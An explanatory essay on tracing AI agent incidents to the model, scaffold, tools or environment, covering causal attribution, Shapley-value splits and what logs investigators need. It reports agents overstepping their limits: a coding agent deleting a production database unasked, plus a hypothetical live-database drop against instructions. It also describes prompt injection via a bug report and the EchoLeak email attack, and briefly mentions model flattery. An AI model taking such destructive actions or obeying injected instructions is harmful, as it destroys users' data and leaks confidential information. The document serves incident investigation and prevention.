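# Tracing AI agent incidents to the model or the scaffold

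## What are the layers of an AI agent, and who controls each one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can edit files, send messages, buy things or change a database, often over dozens of steps with nobody approving each one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Some agents have since done real damage. Finding the cause is harder than with ordinary software because several companies usually build and run the parts of one agent, and a harmful act can start in any of them.

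The central layer of an agent is the *model*, a trained network that turns input text into output text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they don't change between uses. The model cannot open a file by itself. It needs a *scaffold*, the software that builds the model's input, carries out its proposed actions and decides when to retry or stop. Many papers call this software the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reserves that name for software with four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

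*Tools* are the programs or services the agent can call, such as a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The *environment* is everything outside the agent that its actions affect, including people. Authors divide these layers slightly differently. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) counts tools as part of the harness, except for their internals. Counting them separately is more useful to an investigator because a different company often runs them. The *provider* is the company that trains the model and usually serves it, and the *operator* is the person or company that configures and runs an agent built on that model.

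### One turn of the loop

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, give a compact notation for what happens at each step $t$. The environment is in some state $e_t$: these files, those database records. It gives off a raw signal $x_t$, for instance the printed output of the last command. The scaffold then does two things before the model receives anything:

$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t).$$

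Observe turns the raw signal into an observation $o_t$ that the model can use, perhaps by cutting a long printout. Context combines the goal $g$ with the history of observations $o_{\le t}$. The symbol $\mu_t$ stands for the scaffold's runtime memory, the summaries and notes it keeps between steps. The result $c_t$ is the *context*, everything the model has to read before it produces its next output. That output is a random draw:

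$$y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

The sign $\sim$ means that $y_t$ is sampled from a probability distribution, so the same context can yield different outputs on different runs. The environment does not appear in the formula, so a fact that the scaffold left out of $c_t$ can influence $y_t$ only if the model learned it in training.

The output may be plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool. The scaffold checks the request against its permissions and budgets and translates it into an operation. This operation is the action $a_t$, which a tool executes. The environment then moves to a new state, $e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$, the scaffold updates its memory, and the result of the action becomes part of the next raw signal.

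The later analysis of incidents depends on distinguishing the model's output $y_t$ from the executed action $a_t$. The model proposes actions, but the scaffold determines what runs. A single model output may lead to no executed action or to several (Zhang and colleagues), and Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". Ordinary bugs can also cause a mismatch between output and action. Joshi's examples include a connection that drops while the model is still writing, after which the scaffold runs the half-written call, and a command that keeps running after the scaffold has discarded the reply that started it. A model can also announce an action in its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts) and then make no tool call, which Zhang and colleagues observed in 40.5% of one model's attempts under one scaffold.

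The symbol $M$ covers both the weights and the *serving layer* they run on, which is the hardware and software the provider uses to answer requests. The serving layer includes the routing of requests to particular model versions, the numerical precision and the sampling settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, name hidden routing and provider-side updates among the reasons why an AI system's behaviour is hard to reproduce. The context also combines text from different people. It contains the operator's standing instructions, called the *operator prompt*, and the user's request.

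*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) represents the whole system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where $H$ is the harness, $E$ is the environment and $U$ is the user or institution that delegates authority. The paper distinguishes $U$ from the human who approves or interrupts individual actions, and from the people who bear the consequences, who may not have delegated any authority.

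### A deleted database

In a hypothetical example of the loop, a small firm keeps hotels' booking records in a live database named `bookings` and has a copy for experiments named `bookings-test`. A developer there asks a coding agent to make a failing sign-in test pass. The agent has shell access, and a password file on the developer's machine gives access to both databases.

The agent has run the tests. The raw signal $x_t$ is three thousand lines of output, ending in an error about duplicate customer rows, and the scaffold keeps the last two hundred lines as $o_t$. It builds the context $c_t$ from the operator prompt, the developer's request, the tool descriptions, the earlier steps and the new observation. The provider's servers run the model on that context. The model's output $y_t$ contains a sentence about starting from clean data and a tool call with the shell command `dropdb bookings`,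 which would delete the live database. The scaffold checks the command against its list of commands that need a person's approval, finds no match and passes it to the shell as $a_t$. The password is valid, so the command runs. In state $e_{t+1}$ the hotels' records are gone, and the shell prints nothing, as it normally does when a command succeeds.

The trouble could still have begun in several places. In the environment, a colleague might have switched the two databases' names that morning, or an outsider might have written in a bug report, which the agent read a few steps earlier, that the way to fix duplicate rows is to drop `bookings`. Engineers call such hidden instructions a *prompt injection*. The developer might have typed the wrong name in the request. The operator prompt might state that every database on the machine is disposable and that the agent should never stop to ask.

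The scaffold could have caused the deletion either when it prepared the model's input or when it ran the model's output. In preparing the input, it may have cut the one line of test output that gave the live server's address, or replaced the early conversation with a summary that left out the developer's warning. In running the output, it may have executed a command the model never proposed. If the connection dropped while the model was writing `dropdb bookings-test`, the scaffold could have run only the part that had arrived, `dropdb bookings`, which deleted the live database.

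A tool can do the same without any odd command if its description is "resets the test database" but its code resets whichever database the password file lists first. In the serving layer, the provider may have switched the request to a different version of the model, or a numerical fault may have made a very unlikely word likely. The model itself may also be at fault, as when the context includes the live database's name and an instruction not to delete it, but $y_t$ is still `dropdb bookings`.

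The database server's log would look much the same in all these versions, with a valid password followed by a deletion. The differences between them are in $x_t$, $o_t$, $c_t$ and $y_t$, which are mostly on other people's machines.

A similar incident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes rental-management software. Its developers were using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent deleted the company's production database, which was hosted by Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both Cursor running Claude and Railway's infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

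Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token stored on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the creation steps did not make it obvious which one to pick. Railway's API then deleted the data immediately, whereas a deletion through its dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, the agent treated deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated; nobody had told it to delete a database.

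Accounts differ even on the extent of the damage. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists a 30-hour outage, the loss of all backups and significant data loss. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data.

### Who controls what, and who has the records

Four companies were involved in the PocketOS deletion, and that is not unusual. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so most agent developers build on a model they did not train. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent, but HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure them. Neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see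 what the other contributed.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Who usually holds its records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider | Provider: weights, training records, version history |
| Serving layer | Provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Whoever runs the servers: inputs, outputs, times, accounts, routing |
| Scaffold | Operator, or the company whose scaffold the operator uses | The same party: transcripts, settings, approvals |
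| Operator prompt | Operator, sometimes on a template from the scaffold's maker | Operator's configuration files; the provider receives a copy with the model's input |
| User's request | User | Scaffold's transcript; the provider receives a copy with the model's input |
| Tools | The maker or host of each tool; the operator grants access | The tool's host: access logs. The scaffold's transcript: calls and results |
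| Environment | Owners of the systems, and anyone who can write to them | Those owners: server logs, audit logs, backups |

The division between provider and operator is sharpest at the provider's interface. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a provider that logs the input, output, time, session and account of every model call but cannot see the agent's tools, execution environment or effects. The operator can see these. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, notes that the operator's authority also ends at the interface, so an operator unhappy with the model can only choose another one, negotiate its contract or rely on whatever duties regulators impose on the provider.

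Someone with access to a layer may still find that its records were never kept or have been deleted. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) analyzed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. They recovered conversations, settings, tool calls and results from the disk, but OpenClaw does not store the exact context it sends to the model, and it deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. It saves only the reasoning that the model's provider returns, which for several leading models is a summary.

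On the provider's side, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers *zero data retention*, an agreement not to keep them at all. Records can also be hard to trust. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, states that "the record is produced by the suspects". In the invented case, the scaffold that may have run half a command also wrote the transcript.

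### Incidents and attribution

Ezell and colleagues define an agent *incident* as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. The OECD definition they quote lists the harms as injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a *hazard*. If the scaffold had stopped `dropdb bookings` and asked the developer first, the model's output would have been the same, but the event would have been a hazard rather than an incident.

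*Attribution* is a supported finding about how much each layer contributed to an incident. Gruber and Hilgert class it as interpretation because investigators are working out how the evidence they have already recovered fits together, without recovering any more. People use the word for at least three questions, and the answers can differ within one incident.

One question is which layer emitted the act, meaning where the harmful instruction first appeared in the form that took effect. Comparing $y_t$ with $a_t$ in a complete trace, the ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, can often settle this. The model emitted the deletion in the main version of the invented case, and the scaffold emitted it in the version with the dropped connection.

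An act can have causes outside the layer that produced it. Suppose an outsider planted the instruction in the bug report. The model still emitted the command, but the outsider's text, the missing approval rule and the password file that gave access to both databases all contributed to the loss. Deciding how much each contributed is a separate problem.

Legal responsibility depends on rules as well as facts, so a finding about what caused an incident may inform a legal judgment but cannot replace it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of systems built on them, and the deployers of those systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider, and that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers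 of defective software liable without proof of fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that when a risk arises from the interaction of several companies' technologies, assigning all of it to one company makes no legal sense. It proposes weighing each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm.

Chocron and colleagues use "agent attribution" in another sense, to mean linking an agent's observed behaviour to the customer account behind its model calls. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff could see and contain the attack, but they had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic, and the link emerged only when the two companies' investigations converged. An investigator who knows whose agent it was can ask the right party for records, but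 still has to work out which layer failed. The following sections cover emission and causation, but not liability, which is a matter for the law.

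## What counts as the cause when several layers contributed?

Courts often decide whether an act caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes this *but-for test* as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. For an AI agent, the question is whether the harm would have happened if a given layer had been different. The test works well when a single layer went wrong. In the version of the hotel-booking case with the dropped connection, the live database would have survived if the scaffold had waited for the whole command, so the scaffold's fault was a but-for cause of the loss.

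### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose instead that the model writes `dropdb bookings` against the developer's instruction, and that the scaffold has no rule requiring a person to approve deletions. Either a model that followed the instruction or a scaffold with the rule would have prevented the loss. Both faults correctly pass the but-for test, because each was necessary. But the test doesn't show how to divide the loss between them, and the provider and the operator can each truthfully say that a better version of the other's layer would have stopped the deletion.

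The but-for test does worse when either fault would have been enough by itself. Suppose the agent files a public bug report. The model types the database password into the text, and the scaffold attaches a transcript containing the same password. If either layer had left the password out, the other would still have exposed it. The test therefore finds that neither layer caused the leak, which is absurd. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses the classic legal example of two fires, lit by different people, that merge before they do their damage.

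The word "different" is also ambiguous. An investigator could compare the model with its previous version, a competitor's model or an imaginary one that never errs. If the comparison is with a perfect model, almost any harmful command the agent proposed counts as the model's fault, even if the scaffold hid half the evidence, because a perfect model would have stopped and asked. The same incidents all count as the scaffold's fault if it is compared with a scaffold that blocks everything harmful. Designers of debugging tools also have to choose a comparison. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step in a failed run, and counts the step as responsible if at least one turns the failure into a success. Trying more corrections could therefore make more steps count as responsible.

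### Actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists have spent decades trying to repair the but-for test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, from claims of *actual causation*, which are about particular events, such as faulty brakes causing this accident. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have revised their definition of actual causation more than once. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls their versions by far the most influential, but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them.

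Their method starts with a list of variables and a set of equations stating how each variable depends on the others. In the 2015 version, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the fact would have prevented the outcome, provided that the investigator may freeze some other variables at the values they actually had.
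3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a fire, then "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause.

The permission to freeze variables is the main departure from the but-for test. To see what it does, suppose the scaffold has a bug that cuts off everything after a hyphen in a database's name. The model writes `dropdb bookings`, which has no hyphen, so the scaffold passes it on unchanged. Had the model correctly written `dropdb bookings-test`, the bug would have turned it into `dropdb bookings` anyway. Let $m=1$ if the model names the live database, $b=1$ if the scaffold has the bug, $c=1$ if the scaffold actually cuts a name, and $d=1$ if the live database is deleted. The equations are

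$$c = b \wedge \neg m, \qquad d = m \vee c,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". In the incident, $m=1$, $b=1$, $c=0$ and $d=1$. Setting $m$ to 0 makes $c$ equal 1, and the database is still lost, so the model's error fails the but-for test. But the scaffold did not in fact cut anything. Freeze $c$ at its actual value of 0, set $m$ to 0, and the database survives. The model's error is therefore an actual cause. Removing the bug never saves the database while $m$ is 1, whatever else the investigator freezes, so the bug is not a cause of this deletion, although it will probably cause another one.

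This result depends on having the variable $c$ in the equations. Halpern's 2014 paper illustrates the general point with a shooting. To show which of two gunmen killed the victim, a prosecutor needs some fact that would differ depending on who fired the fatal shot, such as the side from which the bullet entered. Here the fact is whether the command changed between the model's output and the shell, which an investigator can establish only if someone kept the model's output.

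Under the 2015 definition, the model's text and the scaffold's attachment are each part of one joint cause of the password leak. When both faults are necessary, each is a separate cause. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions did not make this distinction.

A verdict of this kind depends on the equations used. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge in *Causes and Explanations* that two closely related sets of equations can give opposite answers. Halpern considers this an advantage because it shifts the argument to which description of the world is better. That is fair, but investigators still have to choose what to include in the description, especially when it comes to safeguards that nobody installed. The hotel records might have survived if the scaffold had required approval, if the password had covered only the test database, or if any of the developer's colleagues had happened to look at the screen,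 though nobody would call the colleagues' inattention a cause.

Halpern addresses this by adding a ranking of what is normal, based on how often things happen, morals and agreed rules. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, it can count as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard for strength. If it met the standard, the blame falls on the circumstances of the crash. By the same reasoning, a missing approval rule is a stronger candidate for a cause where an industry standard or a contract requires one. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that such judgments are partly subjective, but deny that this makes causation itself wholly subjective.

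Even with the equations settled, actual causation has no degrees. Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed a *degree of responsibility* of $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate cause. A voter in an 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five other votes must change first. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Each layer scores 1/2 in the password leak, but when both faults were necessary, each scores 1. The scores need not add up to one, so they cannot be used as shares of a loss.

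### Dividing a harm rate between two layers

A method that does produce shares comes from game theory. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result among the parties that produced it. Suppose investigators can run an agent many times on the same task, with a faulty or a sound model and a faulty or a sound scaffold, and count how often it does harm. (Running such experiments is a problem of its own.) They find these rates:

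| | Sound scaffold | Faulty scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 1% | 10% |
| Faulty model | 4% | 40% |

The two faults together raise the harm rate from 1% to 40%, an increase of 39 percentage points. Repairing only the model would lower the rate to 10%, a drop of 30 points, and repairing only the scaffold would lower it to 4%, a drop of 36. These drops total 66 points, far more than the 39-point increase. Adding each fault separately to a sound system gives a total that is too small, because the model's fault alone adds 3 points and the scaffold's alone adds 9, for a total of only 12.

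The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the faults could have been added:

| Order | Points added by the model's fault | Points added by the scaffold's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 4 − 1 = 3 | 40 − 4 = 36 |
| Scaffold first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Average | **16.5** | **22.5** |

The two averages add up to 39. In symbols, if $v$ is the harm rate with the listed faults present, the model's share is

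$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(M)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(M,S)-v(S)\big].$$

The model fault alone adds 3 points and the scaffold fault alone adds 9. The remaining 27 points of the 39-point rise are *interaction*, harm that appears only when both faults are present. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, giving each layer 13.5 points. The model's 16.5 points are therefore the 3 that its fault adds alone plus the 13.5 assigned to it by this splitting rule.

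Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found the same double counting when comparing steps in an agent's run. If a failure requires two bad steps, each one looks fully responsible when the other stays bad, but looks irrelevant when the other is likely to go right. Shah tested the Shapley value on an artificial case with a known answer, in which the failure required two steps to go wrong together and a third step had no effect. The two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about zero. The total was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

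Causes within a single layer can also interact. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to the model's training had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the flattery.

The table's harm rates describe many runs, but they also bear on a single incident. Of every 40 harmful runs with both faults, at most 10 would have been harmful with a sound model, so at least 30 would not have been harmful without the model's fault. By the same reasoning, at least 36 would not have been harmful without the scaffold's fault. At least 26 runs must therefore belong to both groups. So in most of these incidents, both faults were necessary for the harm, and no further evidence about the individual run could make either one the sole cause.

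### Why the split depends on the baseline

The figures of 16.5 and 22.5 depend on what "sound" means. Suppose the sound scaffold in the table asks for approval before every deletion, while the ordinary scaffold of the day asks only before some. Suppose also that with the ordinary scaffold, the harm rate is 5% for a sound model and 20% for the faulty one. Using the ordinary scaffold as the baseline doesn't change the incident or the rates with the faulty scaffold, which are still 10% and 40%, but the rise to be explained is now 35 points, from 5% to 40%. The model's fault adds 15 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 22.5. The scaffold's fault adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 12.5.

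The larger share has moved from the scaffold to the model without any new evidence about either. A provider therefore has reason to argue for the strict scaffold as the standard of comparison, and an operator has reason to argue for the ordinary one.

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine-learning systems have the same difficulty. The method is appealing because it is provably the only one with certain fairness properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a neutral baseline, or reference point, rarely exists for the tabular data it studies. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, because different baselines are suited to different questions.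 Incident reports could do the same with little extra work.

Whether the two faults interact depends on the unit of measurement. In the original table, the model's fault multiplies the harm rate by four whether the scaffold is sound or faulty, and the scaffold's fault multiplies it by ten with either model, so the faults do not interact when measured in ratios. Percentage points are better for dividing a loss because they correspond to numbers of harmful runs, but an interaction of 27 points does not by itself show that the faults combine in some special way.

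### Three types of factors

Investigators have to decide which faults to look for before they can measure any of them. Ezell and colleagues offer a checklist adapted from accident analysis in fields such as aviation. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three types, which correspond to the layers of an agent as follows:

| Type | What it includes | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, operator prompt, scaffolding | Model, operator prompt, scaffold |
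| Contextual factors | Definition of the task, tools, information the agent reads | User's request, tools, environment |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action | Visible in the agent's behaviour; the source may be any layer |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but system and contextual factors give rise to them. The term "cognitive error" describes a flaw in what an agent does and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. One example is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was that the scaffolding caught neither the instructions nor the leak, and the contextual factor was the email itself. The cognitive error could not be determined from public information.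 Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have recognized them and complied anyway.

The paper acknowledges that the line between system and contextual factors "can sometimes blur". For example, a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour in training, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. The paper advises analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy, or both if necessary.

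That advice makes sense for prevention, but the scheme does not by itself settle whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. It counts both training and scaffolding as system factors, even though different companies may control them. Classifying an error as cognitive doesn't settle the question either. If the agent in the hotel case overlooked the live server's address, it made an error of observation. The source is the scaffold if it cut the line containing the address before the model received it, and the model if the line was in the context. Ezell and colleagues list the records that would help test such hypotheses, and an investigator who has them can divide the system factors further.

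### Is there a root cause?

Many safety engineers think it is a mistake to search for a single root cause. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that losses increasingly come from interactions among parts that are all working as designed. One of her cases is the 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. The staff were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the original tests. The ethylbenzene and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the exhaust to keep liquid out of it, as designed. This trapped the gas, and the reactor burst even though no safety device had failed.

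Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes. The lowest level consists of the events, such as the trapped gas at Moerdijk. The second consists of the conditions that produced the events, such as a flawed design or a worker's mistake, and the third consists of the reasons those conditions existed. There, the reasons included poor control of changes, startup instructions that no safety expert had reviewed, and government inspectors who looked mainly at paperwork. Her accident analysis method, CAST, traces how each level of control, up to management and regulators, failed to keep the system within safe limits.

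Naming one root cause ends the investigation too early. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the temptation to do this "root cause seduction". Finding a single cause gives people an illusion of control, so they fix the symptom and the same accident happens again. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organization, describe the choice of a root cause from a chain of events as arbitrary and note that investigators can always pick something the human operator did.

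The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern fairly well. According to Railway, its API carried out a valid request, and only the agent's decision to delete went against what people had asked for. If investigators stopped at that decision, the next agent would still have an account-wide token and an API that deletes immediately.

Courts, though, have to decide who pays, so they cannot stop at a list of contributing factors. Ferey and Dehez discuss an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*, in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2022). An employee with a leg weakened by polio fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It charged the bank with all of the first sum and 25% of the second, because the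 fall had brought her to the hospital. It charged the trust with the remaining 75%. Ferey and Dehez show that this division is a Shapley value with unequal weights. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential American statement of injury law, also recommends dividing the harm by causation where possible, then dividing each indivisible part by responsibility.

Ferey and Dehez also set limits on a fair division. No party should pay less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm its participation added. In the example with the 39-point rise, the model's share must therefore be between 3 and 30 points, and the scaffold takes the rest. Causation alone cannot narrow that range. A court that thought the operator three times as responsible as the provider for the 27 points of interaction would assign 9.75 points to the model and 29.25 to the scaffold. The equal split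 is only a default for when there is no reason to favour either side.

Ezell and colleagues report that a 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents but did not explain how to conduct one. The term can cover several causes. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of a handbook on failures in high-technology systems, uses "root causes" for the factors that threaten future safety, rather than those that only characterize one incident. In that sense, the unused hyphen bug is a root cause worth reporting, even though it did not cause the deletion that led to its discovery.

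Leveson makes a strong case against naming one root cause, but her objection does not rule out assigning shares of the failure. An investigator can report 3 points for the model, 9 for the scaffold and 27 for the combination without calling any of them the root cause. Her objection does show that such a report is incomplete, because deadlines, poor training and weak oversight are not layers of the agent and would receive no share. The report should cover them when it explains why the faulty layers were in use.

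Engineers need a narrower finding because they have to decide what to repair. With the rates above, a team that could fix only one layer should fix the scaffold, which brings the harm rate down to 4% rather than 10%, and it can see this without calculating a Shapley value. The risk is that engineers repair the wrong part. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents from their own failures, is based on the principle that a failure does not show that the model should change. Where feasible, it repeats the failed case while varying the model, the instructions and the tools or scaffold independently. If that does not isolate the cause, it records the failure as "multi-cause or unknown", so that engineers do not train the model to work around a broken tool.

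## Which logs are needed to reconstruct what happened?

The tests in the previous section require facts about a run that investigators have to get from logs, such as whether the command changed between the model's output and the shell. Many logs are little more than lists of actions. In the hotel case, such a list would have one relevant entry, `dropdb bookings`, and it would be identical whether the model picked the live database, the scaffold cut the name short or an outsider planted the instruction in a bug report.

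### Why a list of actions is not enough

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 failures from an existing benchmark whose traces record what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In at least 21% of the cases, developers could not reliably tell which agent and which step were responsible. When the researchers re-ran the system behind one of these cases to recover the missing inputs, most of the ambiguity disappeared. They then collected 220 failed runs with complete traces and had language models look for the decisive step. Among methods that only read the trace, the best found the step in 30% of runs when the trace was complete and 19% when the inputs were left out. These were failed test tasks rather than harmful incidents, but judging an output requires knowing what the model had read in either case.

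A list of actions also leaves out what authorized them. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorized the recipient or whether the message contained private data. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish actions that a log covers from actions that an investigator can recover from it. For example, if a log records a database call but omits the query, it covers the call, but an investigator can't recover from it what the agent asked the database to do.

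Logs also need to record the steps surrounding an action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or got around it.

### What to record at each boundary

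The logs should record what crosses each boundary between layers, so that an investigator can compare what went into a layer with what came out.

| Boundary | What to record | What the records help to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Environment to scaffold | Raw tool results, before the scaffold shortens them | A misleading source and a scaffold that cut something out |
| Scaffold to model | The exact context, with operator prompt, tool descriptions and summaries; model and version requested; sampling settings | Information the model never received and information it disregarded |
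| Model to scaffold | Raw output before parsing; chain of thought, as far as the provider returns it; the reason the output ended; the model version that answered | A bad proposal and a parsing fault |
| Within the scaffold | The action as parsed; the permission rule applied, the decision and who made it; retries; scaffold version and settings | A command the model wrote and one the scaffold altered or repeated |
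| Scaffold to tool | Tool version; arguments as received; credentials used; results and errors | A bad request and a tool that did something else |
| Tool to environment | The relevant state before and after; the environment's own logs | The effect that the tool reported and the one it had |

The logs have to include the exact text of the context. Rebuilding it later from a template and the conversation history means running the same assembly code that may be at fault, possibly in a newer version. For the same reason, Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact model and system version and settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) and the random seed. They also want developers to keep change logs for training and scaffold code.

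Storing every context in full is wasteful because each one repeats most of the previous one. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at each step has a history of 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, but its contexts add up to $2000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100)$, or 10.1 million tokens. A scaffold can instead store each message once and log which messages it sent in each call, and in what order. This data can be captured without rewriting the agent. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the model's interface to copy every request and reply.

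Privacy is a harder problem than storage because a full log of the hotel case would contain customers' names and probably the database password. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the full log for investigators who ask for it. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an incident is more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

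### Finding the first departure

With these records, an investigator can look for the first boundary at which something departed from its specification:

1. Put the records of the harmful step in the order in which the data flowed, from the raw tool result to the change in the environment.
2. For each layer, write down what it should have done with the input it received. For the scaffold and the tools, this comes from their documentation and settings. For the model, it comes from the instructions in the context and the provider's published rules for its behaviour.
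3. Starting from the raw tool result, find the first layer whose output differs from what it should have been.
4. Ask whether the input to that layer was already wrong. An input can be correctly formatted but false or incomplete. If it was wrong, go back to the step where the error entered and start again there.
5. If the input was sound, the fault began in that layer. Continue to the end of the trace anyway, noting every later layer that should have caught the fault.
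6. If a record is missing, report only that the fault lies between the nearest surviving records on either side.

Here are short traces of two versions of the hotel deletion. In run A, the scaffold's parser has the bug that cuts off everything after a hyphen. In run B, the parser works.

| Record | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw test output | 3,000 lines, ending in an error about duplicate rows | Same |
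| 2. Context | Last 200 lines, and the developer's instruction: "`bookings` is live, never delete it. Use `bookings-test`." | Same |
| 3. Raw model output | `dropdb bookings-test`, ended normally | `dropdb bookings`, ended normally |
| 4. Parsed action | `dropdb bookings` | `dropdb bookings` |
| 5. Permission check | No rule matched, allowed | Same |
| 6. Shell | Ran `dropdb bookings`, no errors | Same |
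| 7. Database server | `bookings` present before, absent after | Same |

From the fourth record on, the runs are identical. In run A, the model received the warning and proposed a permitted command, but the parser changed the database name when it should have passed it on unchanged. The first departure is therefore between records 3 and 4, in the scaffold. In run B, the context was accurate, but the model named the database it had been told to leave alone, and the parser copied the command correctly. The first departure is therefore between records 2 and 3, in the model.

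The permission check followed its settings in both runs, so the procedure shows no departure there. The procedure cannot detect when a specification is itself bad, so an investigator has to look for missing safeguards separately by comparing the system with a baseline, as in the previous section.

The version with the dropped connection would be harder to diagnose, because the scaffold's copy of the raw output would contain the same command as in run B. The only sign of the fault would be that no reason was recorded for why the output ended. The provider's copy, if it still existed, might contain the rest of the name.

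Step 4 matters most when the model seems to be at fault. Suppose the context in run B had contained a summary that omitted the developer's warning. The model's command would still look wrong to anyone who had read the whole conversation, but its input would already have been defective, so the investigator would go back to the step where the scaffold wrote the summary. If nobody had ever given a warning, the finding would depend on how much caution the investigator took as the baseline for a model.

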